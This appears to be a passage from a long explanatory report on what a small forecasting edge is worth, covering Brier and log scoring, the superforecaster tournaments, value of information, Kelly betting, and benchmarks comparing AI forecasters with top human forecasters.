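# What a small edge in forecasting is worth in competitive contests

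## How forecasting accuracy is measured and when it is worth something

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance that a parliament passes a bill before the summer. Traders, generals and campaign managers act on judgements like this every day, mostly without writing down a number. Meteorologists developed methods for scoring these forecasts around the mid-twentieth century. From 2011, psychologists used the same methods to find people who were unusually good at forecasting politics and war, and computer scientists now test AI models in similar ways.

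If only one small group could predict events, rivals' moves and political outcomes somewhat better than the best human forecasters, how much money, military advantage or political power would it gain?

Intuition is a poor guide to the value of better forecasts, because people easily confuse being somewhat better with knowing what will happen. A group whose probabilities are a few points closer to the truth than everyone else's will still see unlikely things happen regularly. Its gain depends on its edge, meaning how much more accurate its forecasts are than those its rivals act on, and on whether it faces decisions in which a few points matter. Simple arithmetic helps a great deal in estimating both.

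### Scoring a probability

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is not wrong just because the day stays dry. Counting how often the outcome a forecaster considered more likely actually happens does not help much either. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI forecasters, gives the example of an event whose true chance is 60%. Alice puts it at 60% and Bob at 100%. Both would name the same outcome and be right 60% of the time, although Alice's probability is exactly right and Bob is badly overconfident.

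The most common remedy comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to shade their numbers. The Brier score takes the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, squares that gap, and averages the squares over many forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a permanent 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Alice can expect 0.24 and Bob 0.40. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and anyone comparing older results with newer ones has to halve them.)

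How much does a given error cost? Let the true chance be p and the forecast q. With probability p the event happens and the squared error is (1 − q)². Otherwise it is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (p − q)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) comes from the randomness of the outcome, and it remains even when a forecaster knows p exactly. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for being wrong about p. Since that penalty is smallest when q equals p, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses the same short proof as the basis for a test of AI forecasters.

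Because the Brier score squares errors, small ones add little to it. A forecast that is off by 5 percentage points adds 0.05², or 0.0025, which is a hundredth of the 0.25 that comes from unavoidable noise on an evenly balanced question. An error of 10 points adds 0.01, and one of 20 points adds 0.04. Published Brier scores therefore tend to bunch together, and a difference in the third decimal place can reflect a real difference in knowledge.

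The Brier score partly measures calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. In an early check of 85 rain forecasts that Brier published, it rained only half the time when forecasters put the chance at 80% or higher. But calibration alone is easy to achieve and not very useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. This forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. Brier's worked example has ten forecasts and three rainy days. On today's 0-to-1 scale, a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecasts, which ranged widely, scored about 0.095.

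An edge over a well-functioning prediction market must also come mostly from resolution. On these markets, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. The prices are already close to calibrated, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out, so a forecaster who wants to beat them must be better than the traders at separating more likely events from less likely ones.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Zero is perfect. A forecast of 70% earns −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not, and someone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen scores minus infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, defends that harshness with the case of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. The expected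 cost of forecasting q when the truth is p is, under this score,

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

a quantity known as the relative entropy between p and q. For small errors it comes to roughly (p − q)² divided by 2p(1 − p), so it rises steeply for events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible, whereas the Brier cost is the same everywhere on the scale. Compare a forecast of 46% for an event with a true chance of 50% and a forecast of 1% for an event with a true chance of 5%. Both are 4 points off and both cost 0.0016 in Brier score. In log score the costs are 0.003 and 0.041, a ratio of about thirteen to one.

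Researchers have begun to use these scores for training as well as testing. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares the log score, the Brier score and three related scores as rewards for training large language models to forecast.

Neither score can be reliably compared across different sets of questions. A forecaster who knows only how often it rains gets a Brier score of 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events. A Brier score of 0.10 means little without someone else's score on the same questions at the same time.

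### The superforecasters

The usual benchmark for human forecasting comes from a competition that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Its stated aim, in the programme description *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, was to make intelligence forecasts much more accurate by eliciting, weighting and combining many people's judgements. Five university-based teams competed on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. The Good Judgment Project, a team built around the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year.

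Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe how the project selected its best forecasters. It recruited 2,246 volunteers for the first year, ranked them by Brier score, and took roughly the top 2%, or sixty people, five from each of the twelve experimental groups. For the second year it placed them in five elite teams of twelve and called them superforecasters. The project repeated the selection at the end of each later year.

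These sixty did not drift back towards the average, as they should have if the first year's ranking had been mostly luck. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, their first-week forecasts averaged 0.125 on the 0-to-1 scale, against 0.20 for ordinary teams with training in probability and 0.23 for untrained people working alone. In the last week, when the outcome was often becoming clear, the figures were 0.035, 0.08 and 0.13. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, so the raw gaps are a little rough, but the superforecasters were still far ahead when the researchers standardised the scores within each question. Their first-week lead of 0.075 over trained teams is thirty times the penalty for a 5-point error.

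It is harder to say how much of this was talent, because the project changed the superforecasters' surroundings when it selected them. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, when the average was below two, and worked with equally keen colleagues. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a later article from the project, describes them as partly discovered and partly created.

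When superforecasters distinguished between probabilities such as 62% and 70%, the difference evidently carried information. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that rounding everyone's forecasts to the seven grades of likelihood that US intelligence analysts use made untrained forecasters' average scores half a percent worse and superforecasters' 6% worse.

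According to the same chapter, the project's forecasts were 30% more accurate than those of professional analysts, some of whom had classified material. That comparison used the analysts' internal prediction market, so part of the gap may come from how each side combined its forecasts. When IARPA (2017) released the tournament data, it highlighted the finding that an average of forecasts from the historically most accurate forecasters beats individual forecasters. For this reason, "the superforecasters' score" in later comparisons often means the score of a pooled forecast, which is harder to beat than any one person's score.

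Even good forecasters lose on particular questions. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20% and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The question resolved as yes, and the trained teams scored worse than untrained people working alone.

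Separating skill from accidents like this takes a long record. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a forecaster who beats the market by 0.02 in Brier score needs about 350 resolved questions before a test has an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. A steady 5-percentage-point advantage on evenly balanced questions improves the score by only 0.0025 per question, and chance moves the result on any one question by about twenty times that. Establishing such an edge by the usual statistical standards would take about 3,000 independent questions. A group could have one for years without being able to prove it, or could wrongly believe it had one.

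### When a forecast changes a decision

An accurate forecast is worth nothing by itself. The decision analyst Ronald Howard illustrated this in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, with a construction company preparing a sealed bid for a government contract that will go to the lowest bidder. The problem is to find the most the company should pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid.

If the company knows that number, it bids just below it whenever the price would still cover its expected costs, and otherwise doesn't bid. Without it, the company has to guess, weighing the larger profit from a high bid against the better chance of winning with a low one. Howard calculates the value of information as the expected profit from the best decision with the forecast minus the expected profit from the best decision without it. The spy's report is therefore worth nothing to the company, however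 accurate, if the company would have made the same bid anyway.

A forecast can be better than common knowledge and still be worth nothing if it doesn't change what a group does. Suppose an action costs 40 and brings in 100 if it succeeds, and everyone puts the chance of success at 50%. Acting is worth 50 − 40 = 10 on average, so a group with no private forecast acts. Now give the group a private, perfectly calibrated forecast that is 55% half the time and 45% the other half. Acting is worth 15 at 55% and 5 at 45%, so the group acts either way and still averages 10.

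Suppose instead that the private forecast comes out at 70% or 30%, equally often. At 70%, acting is worth 30. At 30%, acting would lose 10, so the group holds back and gets 0. The average is now 15, so the forecast is worth 5. A perfect forecast would be worth 20.

The break-even chance in this example is 40%, and a forecast has value only if it sometimes falls below that. The 55-or-45 forecaster's Brier score beats that of a constant 50% forecast by 0.0025, and the 70-or-30 forecaster's beats it by 0.04, but the score doesn't take the break-even chance into account. If the cost of acting rises from 40 to 50, the break-even chance rises to 50%. The group can then use the 55-or-45 forecast to decide when to act, and the forecast is worth 2.5.

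A small edge in forecasting helps only in close calls, where the two options are nearly as good as each other. Choosing the right one therefore gains little relative to the stakes, such as 2.5 on a prize of 100. A group with a small edge gets rich or powerful only if the stakes are enormous or it faces many close calls. Many political and military decisions are not close. For example, a government that would give up a war only if the chance of defeat reached 90% gains nothing on that decision from learning that the chance is 60% rather than 50%.

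A forecast can also lose much of its value if its wording misleads the person who decides. Mellers and colleagues recall that in 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff estimated that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author later explained that he had expected readers to understand this as "not too good". Kennedy apparently thought it meant better odds and went ahead with the invasion.

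### Turning an edge into growth

Markets offer many decisions that a small difference in forecast can change. A contract's price, read as a probability, is roughly other traders' estimate of the chance. It is also the break-even point for a buyer. Trading costs aside, a bettor whose estimate differs from the price by a few points therefore always has a reason to trade.

In this setting, a forecast is valuable when it disagrees with the prevailing odds and turns out to be right, but a forecaster can score well without doing this. MacKay describes a football forecasting tournament in the mathematics department at York. With a few matches left, the head of department was in second place, and it emerged that he had been copying the bookmakers' odds throughout. His forecasts were nearly the best in the tournament, but betting on them would have earned him nothing from the bookmakers.

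A bettor who knows better than the price must still decide how much to stake. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, solved this problem at Bell Labs using the example of a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while others are still offering even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything each time and will double the money with every game. If the wire is sometimes wrong, betting everything still gives the highest average winnings, but that average comes from the few gamblers who win every bet, and almost all gamblers go broke. With a 55% chance of being right each time, a bettor who stakes everything ten times in a row has about one chance in 400 of having any money left.

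Kelly's gambler stakes a fixed share of current wealth and picks the share that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Take a contract that costs q and pays 1 if the event happens, where the true chance p is higher than q. A bettor who stakes a share f of their money buys f/q contracts for every unit they own. If the event happens, each unit becomes 1 − f + f/q, and if it does not, each unit becomes 1 − f. Repeated bets multiply wealth, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the long-run growth rate per bet is

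G = p ln(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Growth is fastest where the derivative with respect to f is zero, and solving for f gives

f = (p − q)/(1 − q).

This is the Kelly criterion. Kelly wrote it for betting odds, and *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) restates it for contract prices. With that stake, a win multiplies the bettor's money by p/q and a loss multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The growth rate becomes

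G = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the relative entropy again. The expected log-score gap between a bettor who knows the truth and the market price is the rate at which that bettor's money can grow. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the log score for exactly this reason: whatever a forecaster loses in expected log score by missing the true probability, a Kelly bettor using that forecast loses in growth. If the event is less likely than the price implies, the bettor buys the opposite contract and the same reasoning applies.

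At p = 0.55 and q = 0.50, the bettor stakes 10% of their money, so each bet raises or lowers the total by a tenth. Growth is 0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9, or about 0.005 per bet, and at that rate the money doubles in about 138 bets. The results for other edges against a price of 0.50 are as follows.

| True chance | Brier cost of the market's error | Kelly stake | Growth per bet | Bets needed to double |
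|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0001 | 2% | 0.0002 | 3,466 |
| 55% | 0.0025 | 10% | 0.005 | 138 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 20% | 0.020 | 34 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.082 | 8 |

Growth rises with the square of the edge, so an edge five times as large compounds about twenty-five times as fast. Growth also depends on how likely the event is. When the market underestimates the chance by 4 percentage points, a bettor who pays 46 cents for contracts with a true chance of 50% doubles their money in about 216 bets, while one who pays 1 cent for contracts with a true chance of 5% does so in 17. A forecaster's average Brier score is therefore only a rough guide to what the forecasts could earn.

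All these figures rest on assumptions that rarely hold for real bettors, including that p is known. If a bettor believes the chance is 60% when it is really 55%, the formula prescribes a stake of 20% and growth falls slightly below zero, even though the bettor is right that the market's price is too low. *KellyBench* (2026), a test of AI models on long runs of betting decisions, states the general condition that growth is positive only if the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. A bettor who overshoots the truth by as much as the market falls short of it has therefore lost the advantage. Since it takes thousands of questions to verify a 5-point edge, most bettors who have one are working from an estimate.

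Bettors usually protect themselves by staking only a fraction of what the formula prescribes. In the 55-against-50 case, half the Kelly stake keeps three quarters of the growth, so money typically doubles in about 185 bets, and it leaves room for error in the estimate of p. With the full stake, money should typically double after 138 bets, but even when p is exactly right, the bettor has about a 28% chance of having less at that point than they started with.

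The formula also assumes that the gambler bets repeatedly and reinvests the winnings. Kelly considered a gambler whose wife allows him a dollar a week and no reinvestment. Because his winnings can't compound, he should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. With a 55% chance at even money, he could expect to be about $14 ahead after 138 weeks. How often such bets come up matters as much. Someone who reinvests and finds one a day doubles their money in under five months, while someone who finds four a year needs more than three decades. Investors use the term "breadth" for the number of independent decisions to which an edge applies in a given time, and heads of government tend to have very little of it.

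If fees raise the price of the contract from 50 to 52 cents, the bettor's margin shrinks from 5 points to 3, growth drops by nearly two thirds, and doubling the bankroll takes about 384 bets. At 55 cents, the margin is zero and the bettor has no reason to bet.

For anyone betting large sums, the first assumption to fail is that the price stays fixed. By the arithmetic above, 3,000 bets at 55 against 50 would turn one dollar into more than three million, but long before then the bettor's own purchases would push the price towards 55. Kelly noted in passing that if the odds on an outcome are too generous, extra betting brings them down. Every edge of this sort therefore has a capacity, which is the amount of money that can be bet on it before the betting itself removes the edge. Outside markets there may be no price to move, but an opponent who suspects that someone is predicting them can change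 their plans.

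## How AI forecasters compare with the best human forecasters

The best AI forecasters have roughly caught up with the best human ones. The evidence comes mainly from ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, and FutureEval, a series of tournaments between AI systems and professional forecasters from the website Metaculus. In 2026 neither showed a statistically reliable difference between the leading AI systems and the leading humans, though the margins of error are wide enough that either group could be ahead by a few percentage points. AI forecasters are already much faster and cheaper, and they can cover far more questions.

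### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters consist of a general-purpose language model, such as GPT-5, and a program around it called a scaffold. The scaffold has the model look for information, split the question into parts and make several forecasts, which it then combines.

Metaculus runs dozens of basic forecasting bots to compare the models inside them. Each bot searches the news and gives its model a summary with a prompt of about thirty lines. The prompt includes questions about how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the event could come about or fail to. It also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The bot runs the prompt five times and submits a combination of the answers.

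Cassi, a company with one of the most accurate systems, uses more stages. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe the version that was near the top of ForecastBench at the start of 2026 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. A model first writes sub-questions and search queries. If the question is whether a government will fall, these might cover the size of its majority and how long similar coalitions have lasted. The system then retrieves web pages and discards any that are irrelevant or outdated. Several models make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a single probability. If the question also trades on a prediction market and the price is far from that probability, a model reconsiders the forecast. This last step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

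The AI company xAI did much less. It gave its model the question, web search and a tool for running calculations, had it forecast eight times and averaged the results. At the start of 2026 this system was tied with Cassi's. Averaging helps because some errors in separate forecasts cancel out, although eight runs of one model will share many mistakes.

Many developers also apply a statistical correction before submitting forecasts. If events that a bot puts at 90% happen only 80% of the time, the program can lower such forecasts. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots make this kind of correction and also cap their forecasts, which protects them from the log score's heavy penalties for confident errors. Cassi skips the correction because it finds that current models are already broadly calibrated. Research seems to matter more than the correction, as winning bots used an average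 of 1.7 separate research sources, compared with 1.0 for the others.

Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. The value of scaffolding seems to have grown. Metaculus's best basic bot came second out of 96 entrants in the second quarter of 2025, but its best one in spring 2026 came 18th out of 173.

### ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's benchmark regularly gives AI systems a new set of 500 questions and scores the answers as the outcomes become known. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts.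 The other half are "market questions" from forecasting sites and prediction markets such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the AI systems they now compete with answered later ones. Raw Brier scores from different questions are not comparable, so the institute adjusts them for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, explains the method. On a market question, the benchmark subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's. The superforecasters' Brier score on the 57 resolved market questions was 0.0830, and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how other forecasters did on them. The market and dataset halves count equally towards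 the overall score.

At the start of 2026 superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017, about as much as AI had gained in the previous year. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated that the gap would close in November, but on the benchmark it appears to have closed about four months earlier. The institute tested whether each leading system was less accurate than the superforecasters and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put the superforecasters at least this far ahead about 41% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference real only if this figure is below 5%. However, a high p-value does not prove that two forecasters are equally good, and the institute says only that the AI systems have "likely" reached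 parity.

On market questions alone, Cassi's system scored slightly better than the superforecasters. Dominus puts its adjusted score at −0.0220, which is 0.0047 better than theirs. That gap is roughly the Brier penalty for being 7 percentage points off, but the uncertainty around each score is several times larger.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline dates from 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that about eight of them answered each question under severe time pressure, whereas even a basic commission at the company involves sixteen or more, who can revise their forecasts as news comes in. This is a serious objection, because the superforecasters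 in the original tournament owed some of their accuracy to teamwork and frequent updating.

It is less clear that the age of the human baseline distorts the result. The difficulty adjustment would mislead if the humans had been given questions on which the market is unusually easy to beat, but Dominus finds that correcting for their mix of questions changes their score by only 0.0006. Human forecasters may have improved since 2024, if only because the top ones now use AI for research. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but its results had not appeared by the start of December.

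The comparison may also be unfair to AI systems. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, a reader pointed out that the benchmark compares one AI system with the median of a group of superforecasters. This objection applies less to systems like Cassi's, which already combine several models.

Good Judgment also argues that the questions favour looking up data over judgement. AI has obvious advantages on dataset questions, and even some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend mostly on data series. The results fit this criticism, since AI drew level on dataset questions in May and on market questions only later. About half the market questions also had prices within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left good forecasters little room to distinguish themselves.

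AI systems may be copying market prices to some extent, but copying alone would not produce Cassi's result. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before the deadline, and GPT-4.5, an older model, submitted exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions. A forecaster who submitted this price unchanged would have an adjusted score of about +0.008, because the price is slightly out of date, and most AI systems do worse than that. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some referred to them when explaining their forecasts.

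Finally, developers can enter many systems, so one may come out ahead by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who made this point, and Dominus counts 527 entries by August 2026. That spring, for example, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table of dataset questions, but three of them fell below as more questions resolved. The July result is more convincing because three separate developers reached a similar level. By then, 17 entries were above the superforecasters on the preliminary table.

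### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cups

Metaculus's tournaments avoid several of these problems because humans and bots answer the same questions at the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the spring 2026 season. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus picks for their records on the site, competed against the ten best bots on 99 questions, on topics ranging from elections and wars to petrol prices.

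Metaculus chose the bot team by its performance on 198 other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot get selected. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it together, which partly addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

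To compare the teams, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score based on the log score. If an event happens, the score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability).

If the event does not happen, the formula uses the probabilities that the teams gave to its not happening. A negative average means that the professionals were more accurate. In the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20.03. Since e raised to the power −0.2003 is about 0.82, the bots gave the outcomes that occurred 82% as much probability as the professionals did, on a geometric average. For example, the bots would get about this score if they gave 49% to every outcome that occurred and the professionals gave 60%.

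The score can also be expressed in terms of money, because a gap in log score is the rate at which a Kelly bettor's money grows. If the professionals had bet at full Kelly stakes against market prices set by the bots' forecasts, their money would have shrunk at a rate equal to the head-to-head score divided by 100, or grown if the score was negative. The last column of the table uses this rate to show how quickly the professionals' money would have doubled, ignoring fees and limits on bet size.

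| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent when professionals give 60% to what happens | Questions for professionals to double their money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% | 6 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% | 8 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% | 4 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% | 3 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% | 55 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% | 267 |

The bots showed no sign of progress in the first four seasons, and in the fourth the professionals won by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. Good Judgment was relying on results like these when it cited the professionals' large lead in July 2026. Metaculus published the spring result in September. By then the best bots were using models from the GPT-5 series, and the gap had nearly closed.

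The summer result is even closer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the difference, so if the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time. The change since spring could also easily be due to chance.

With about a hundred questions a season, only a fairly large gap would be detectable. The 95% confidence interval for spring runs from −4.87 to 2.37, and the summer p-value implies a margin of roughly six points either way. Pooling the two seasons gives an average of about −1, with an interval from −4 to 2. So when the professionals give 60% to the eventual outcome, the bots probably give the equivalent of 58% to 61%. Confirming a lead as small as the one in spring would take well over a thousand shared questions, or at least four years of tournaments at the present rate.

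The averages hide large differences on individual questions. The spring interval implies that scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points, roughly the difference between a 60% forecast and a 50% one. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often bigger. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. That would fit Good Judgment's view that AI is strongest where there are data to look up, although the comparison included only 27 numerical questions.

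Individual humans have done better against the bots than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Bots did better combined than alone, and the best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the professional team. But adding weak bots lowers the combined score, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

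The three-day window doesn't test how well people revise a forecast over weeks or months, which is one of their strengths. This is a fair criticism of both FutureEval and ForecastBench. But an AI system can repeat its research every morning at little cost, so longer contests would not necessarily favour people.

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup of about fifty questions that is open to both humans and bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a basic Metaculus bot placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 539 that autumn. These rankings make the bot look better than it was, because many people answered only a few questions. Among the 51 entrants who forecast on more than three quarters of the summer questions, the bot also placed 37th.

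Specialised systems have since done much better. In the spring 2026 Cup, humans finished first and second, and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup on 20 August, while the contest was still under way, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

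Fifty questions are too few to rank the leaders reliably. Partway through the summer, only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. The Cups are better evidence that AI systems are now among the best forecasters than that any one of them is the best.

### Questions that the tournaments leave out

Parity on tournament questions may not carry over to the questions decision-makers care about most. A government considering sanctions, for example, wants a conditional forecast of what will happen if it imposes them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. In November 2026, the institute's experts still thought AI trailed top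 superforecasters on conditional questions, but they were waiting for better measurements.

In Good Judgment's trials, AI models that tried to write forecasting questions on complex topics assumed data that did not exist or left it unclear what would count as a yes. The company's clients mostly want a range of possible outcomes with reasons, whereas ForecastBench has so far asked only yes-or-no questions.

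In one small example, human forecasters did better than an AI system at predicting US interest rates. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the AI system's forecast at one point fell below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but the Fed makes only about eight such decisions a year, and a forecast of 100% would have received the worst possible log score if the Fed had not cut rates.

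On some subjects, the best human and AI forecasters are wrong in the same way. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and that AI then solved one. A single surprise is weak evidence that a 5% forecast was wrong, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. A group with better information about a subject like this could have a considerable edge over both human and AI forecasters.

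### Speed, cost and coverage

For most purposes, the largest practical difference between human and AI forecasters is the work needed to get an answer. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post, the blogger Scott Alexander asks a commercial AI forecaster how likely it is that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. After five minutes it answered 7%, citing 212 sources, and charged $8. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. No one will know for years which answer was best, but they would all lead to much the same decisions.

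Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would need several weeks and tens of thousands of dollars to research such a question. At $8 each, 1,250 AI forecasts would cost $10,000. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one of the Cup's fifty questions, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents on the website of Ethiopia's electoral board, which few human forecasters would have done for a single question.

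AI systems also make many more forecasts than the best human forecasters in these comparisons. In spring 2026, Metaculus released questions to the bots every two hours, day and night, and asked the professionals only a third of them. On ForecastBench, 39 superforecasters took part in one round, while AI systems have made more than 400,000 forecasts on market questions that have since resolved.

A team of superforecasters might study a few dozen questions a year in depth. An AI system that was equally accurate on each question would give its owner much greater breadth. It could check thousands of prices or political decisions to find the few where other people's estimates are badly wrong, and update its forecasts whenever the news changed.

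So far, no small group has exclusive access to this capability. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in Metaculus's spring tournament, and the leading outside developers who answered its survey all used OpenAI models that anyone could pay to use. Alexander estimates that ordinary chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. A competent organisation can get forecasts as good as a top human's for a few dollars each, though one that still relies on its own unaided guesses could be at a real disadvantage.

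## How much better than the best humans a forecaster could be

The best humans and the best AI systems on sale forecast about equally well, so a small group would need a forecaster well beyond both to have a large edge over well-informed rivals. Researchers disagree about whether such a forecaster is possible. Some think that the best forecasters already know nearly everything anyone could know about next year's elections and wars, and that the rest is chance. Others expect AI to become far better than humans, as it did in chess. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) says that there is a limit to how predictable social systems are, but that nobody yet knows where it is.

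### Error that skill can remove

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on course either to hit or to miss, so the 2% reflected only imprecise measurements, and further observations settled the question. This kind of uncertainty is called epistemic. An analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% can't settle the question with more observations, because much of what will decide it hasn't happened yet. This kind of uncertainty is called stochastic or aleatoric. Both examples come from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of their work.

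Most political questions depend partly on things a forecaster can learn and partly on events nobody can foresee. Someone forecasting whether a government will fall by June can study how long similar coalitions lasted, and might find out that a minister is planning to resign, but nobody can know in January that the prime minister will have a stroke in May.

*On the Limits of Prediction* (2026), a theoretical paper on time series, makes the distinction precise. Take the log score with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. A forecaster's expected loss is then

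H(Y | I) + E[D(p* ‖ q)].

H(Y | I) is the uncertainty about the outcome Y that remains after making perfect use of the available information I. The other term is the average relative entropy between that ideal forecast, p*, and the actual forecast, q. Better reasoning can shrink only the relative entropy. But a forecaster who finds more information changes I, which can also shrink H(Y | I), the "irreducible" part of the error. For example, an AI system that reads Ethiopian election results in Amharic has less uncertainty, even if it reasons no better than anyone else.

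### The case for a low ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think that machines dominate chess because it rewards fast calculation, which few real-world tasks do, and that human forecasters are already close to the "irreducible error". They infer this from a general view of human abilities and don't measure it. They also don't say how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

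The most detailed measurements on this side of the argument come from sport. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting markets with a simple formula on thousands of American football games. The formula starts from the home team's usual 58% chance of winning and adds half the difference between the two teams' winning percentages over their last 16 games. Its typical error in predicting the final margin was 13.7 points. The Las Vegas betting market, with more than a billion dollars at stake in a year, had a typical error of 13.3 points, only 3% better.

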